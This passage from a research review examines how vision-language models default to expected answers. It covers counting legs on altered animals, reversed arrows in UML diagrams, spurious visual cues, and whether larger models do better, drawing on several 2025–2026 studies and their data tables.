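Suppose a blurry picture of a dog is 1,000 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. If only one dog in a million has five legs, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 in favour of four, so "four" is the better answer. A clear picture should outweigh the rarity of five-legged dogs. Models don't calculate this explicitly, but a larger language model could plausibly use the picture better, have stronger prior expectations, or both.

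There is much more evidence about expectations than about correction. The best sign of correction is that the 34B LLaVA model resisted misleading words in the sticky-note test, though its size may not be the only reason.

### Counting legs and stripes

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025, *Vision Language Models are Biased*) asked models to count features in altered pictures of familiar things, such as the legs on a five-legged dog or the stripes on a four-striped Adidas shoe. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, made no mistakes on unaltered pictures. On the altered set, which also included flags, game boards and optical illusions, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and on animals with an extra leg it was 2.12%. Across the altered set, 75.70% of their answers were the ones the researchers had predicted from what is normally true of the subject, such as four legs for a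 dog.

To find where the answers go wrong, the researchers examined LLaVA-OneVision-S, which joins a SigLIP encoder to a language model with only 0.5 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers at several points in the model to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and to tell four plain rectangles from five, since rectangles have no usual number.

| Source of the answer | Legs | Rectangles |
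|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the image encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Classifier on the projector's output | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The full model's own answer | 49.71% | 65.52% |

Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it. The full model did answer "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. But most of the information about the extra leg is still present in the last layer, so the language model errs more by not using that information than by erasing it. The rectangle score also shows that this small model counts poorly even without a misleading expectation. Because the researchers made the five-legged animals by editing images of four-legged ones, the classifiers may have detected traces of the editing.

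Comparing two sizes of two open models gives a first indication of what scale does:

| Model | Correct answers | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral, 12B | 12.15% | 58.96% |
| Pixtral Large, 124B | 13.60% | 72.31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 16.62% | 52.56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 13.87% | 67.94% |

The larger models gave the expected answer much more often, but their accuracy was within 3 points of the smaller models'. The additional expected answers mostly replaced other wrong answers. This fits the idea that larger models have stronger priors, but is weak evidence that they are worse at the task.

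Training matters more than size here. Moondream-2B, a very small model trained to point at objects, averaged 33.27% on the altered pictures, while GPT-5 averaged 30.72%. Moondream-2B counted legs correctly 74.36% of the time.

### Models from 2026

The problem persists in newer models. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. They kept most counts small so that a wrong answer would more likely reflect expectation than poor counting. People chose the right number from four options for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, where 77% of their errors gave the usual count.

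Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Two open models from 2026 did better on the altered pictures, with Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) scoring 64.6% and Qwen3.8 (27 billion) scoring 62.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna, also from 2026, scored below both. The models ran without step-by-step reasoning, but turning it on for four models from the Qwen3.5 (February 2026) and Gemma 4 families raised accuracy by only 3.8 points on average.

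In this test, accuracy on altered pictures rose with model size within the open families and the share of expected answers fell, except in Gemma 3, where both trends reversed. The overall trend differs from what Vo and colleagues found for Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, possibly because of the newer models' training or the different pictures. Vo and colleagues also compared only two sizes per family, so their result may apply only to those four models.

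Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so seeing the parrot is enough to trigger the expectation. Alzahrani and colleagues infer that the knowledge comes from the vision side, but the language model could instead recognise a parrot from the image tokens and supply the usual count itself.

They also tested whether models pay too little attention to the parts they have to count. If $z$ is the attention score for an image token covering those parts, they changed it to

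$$\tilde z=z+\log\alpha$$

which multiplies the token's attention weight by $\alpha$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. With $\alpha$ set to 2 or 3 in selected attention heads, average accuracy rose by 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model. Too little attention therefore explains some of the errors, but this correction leaves most of them in place.

Models wrongly gave the usual count more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of pictures) than when one was added (22% to 36%).

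### Reversed arrows

Software engineers use UML class diagrams to show how parts of a program relate. An arrow from "Dog" to "Animal", for example, means that a dog is a kind of animal. In *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026) reversed such arrows and asked models what the diagrams showed. The prompts explained the notation and told the models to ignore what they knew about the names.

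The table gives accuracy with the arrows reversed. The last column adds a third class, with both arrows reversed.

| Language model family and size | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 2B | 21.74% | 35.08% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 76.14% | 44.01% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 80.29% | 32.24% |
| InternVL3.5, 2B | 39.06% | – |
| InternVL3.5, 4B | 1.66% | – |
| InternVL3.5, 8B | 15.00% | – |
| InternVL3.5, 38B | 18.79% | – |

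Size seems to help Qwen3 and hurt InternVL3.5, but a control affects how the InternVL3.5 results should be interpreted. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the names with initials, which carry no expectation, the 4B and 8B models scored only 12.40% and 49.23%. These models couldn't read the arrows reliably, so their low scores on the reversed arrows are weak evidence about the effect of expectations. The 38B model passed this control, with at least 50%, and still did badly on the reversed arrows, so it probably does follow the names.

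Qwen3's improvement is more convincing, but it doesn't carry over to slightly harder diagrams. On diagrams with three classes, the 32B model loses 48 points and falls below the 2B model. Enlarging the pictures barely changed the average gap between ordinary and reversed diagrams, so small print is not the main cause.

GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, scored about the same on ordinary and reversed diagrams with two classes (90.73% and 91.10%), and 86.05% with three classes. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 97.95% on ordinary diagrams to 87.95% on reversed ones and 65.41% with three classes. A capable model can therefore follow the arrow rather than the names, at least when instructed to.

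### Spurious cues in ordinary questions

These tests use pictures designed to contradict an expectation. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* starts from 11,225 questions in existing benchmarks that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers looked for errors with a likely spurious cause, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each such error, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without. They kept the cue if it lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models, which left 124 cues.

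On the original questions, all 15 models tested, from 2025 or earlier, scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The researchers had selected questions with a tempting wrong answer, which makes the low scores weaker evidence against the models. On the generated pictures with the cue, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.45%, compared with 82.02% on ordinary questions.

Size made no consistent difference:

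| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |

With only 124 original questions, each score in the first column has a standard error of about 4 points, so the differences there could easily be due to chance. Still, the 90B Llama model is better at ordinary questions but shows no sign of resisting the cues better.

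Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers trained two models on some of the cues and tested them on original questions involving others:

| Fine-tuning data | Unseen cues, Llama 11B | Unseen cues, Qwen 7B | Ordinary questions, Llama 11B | Ordinary questions, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Generated pictures with misleading cues | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
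| Both | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Training on some misleading cues clearly improves accuracy on unseen ones. The researchers suggest that the models learn to consider the whole scene, and that part of their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions came from shortcuts. But the most obvious answer was always wrong in the pictures with misleading cues, so the models may also have learned to avoid it. That would explain why accuracy rose on unseen cues and fell on ordinary questions. CLIP models trained on hard negatives similarly began to reject true captions with unfamiliar wording.

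### When the smaller model does better

Researchers call it inverse scaling when a larger model does worse than a smaller one. To see how common this is on standard benchmarks, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, gave 19 models 29,386 questions each. The models came from Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, all from 2025, and Molmo 2, described in a 2026 report. Within each family, the researchers compared every pair of sizes on each type of question:

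$$\text{Net}=n_{\text{smaller right, larger wrong}}-n_{\text{larger right, smaller wrong}}$$

A comparison counted as inverse scaling when Net was at least 5 on at least 20 questions. Of the 10,434 comparisons, 375 (3.6%) met this threshold. In one of the strongest cases, the 4B version of Qwen3-VL beat the 32B version by 22 points at choosing the missing piece of a picture.

Larger models still did better overall, outperforming smaller ones in 74.8% of the comparisons. The largest Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models had the highest accuracy in their families on all nine sets of questions. In the three families with more than two sizes, inverse scaling appeared in only 9 of 666 comparisons between the smallest and largest models. Most cases of inverse scaling are therefore local dips between neighbouring or intermediate sizes.

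Chance could produce many of the weaker cases. If two equally good models disagree on 20 questions, the smaller one will reach the threshold about 13% of the time. Only 133 of the 375 cases were statistically significant, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons. But chance is a poor explanation when the same type of question shows inverse scaling in several model families. Thirteen types did so in at least three families, and reasoning about several views of a scene did so in all four.

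Saxena and colleagues then asked both models in each case to reason step by step. Of the 375 cases, 96 still met the threshold and 101 reversed. Some cases would have fallen below the threshold in any retest, because the researchers had picked them for their large differences.

Models in the same family can also differ in image encoder, training data and the share of their parameters they use for each token. Excluding the models that use only some of their parameters reduced the count to 193 cases, so those models don't explain the whole pattern. The study still can't attribute the remaining cases to the language model alone.

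The study doesn't isolate spurious features either. A larger model that does worse at picture puzzles or thermodynamics might be relying on a misleading cue or might be worse at that kind of question. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving every model size in a family pairs of pictures that differ only in the cue, with a control like the initials in the UML test.
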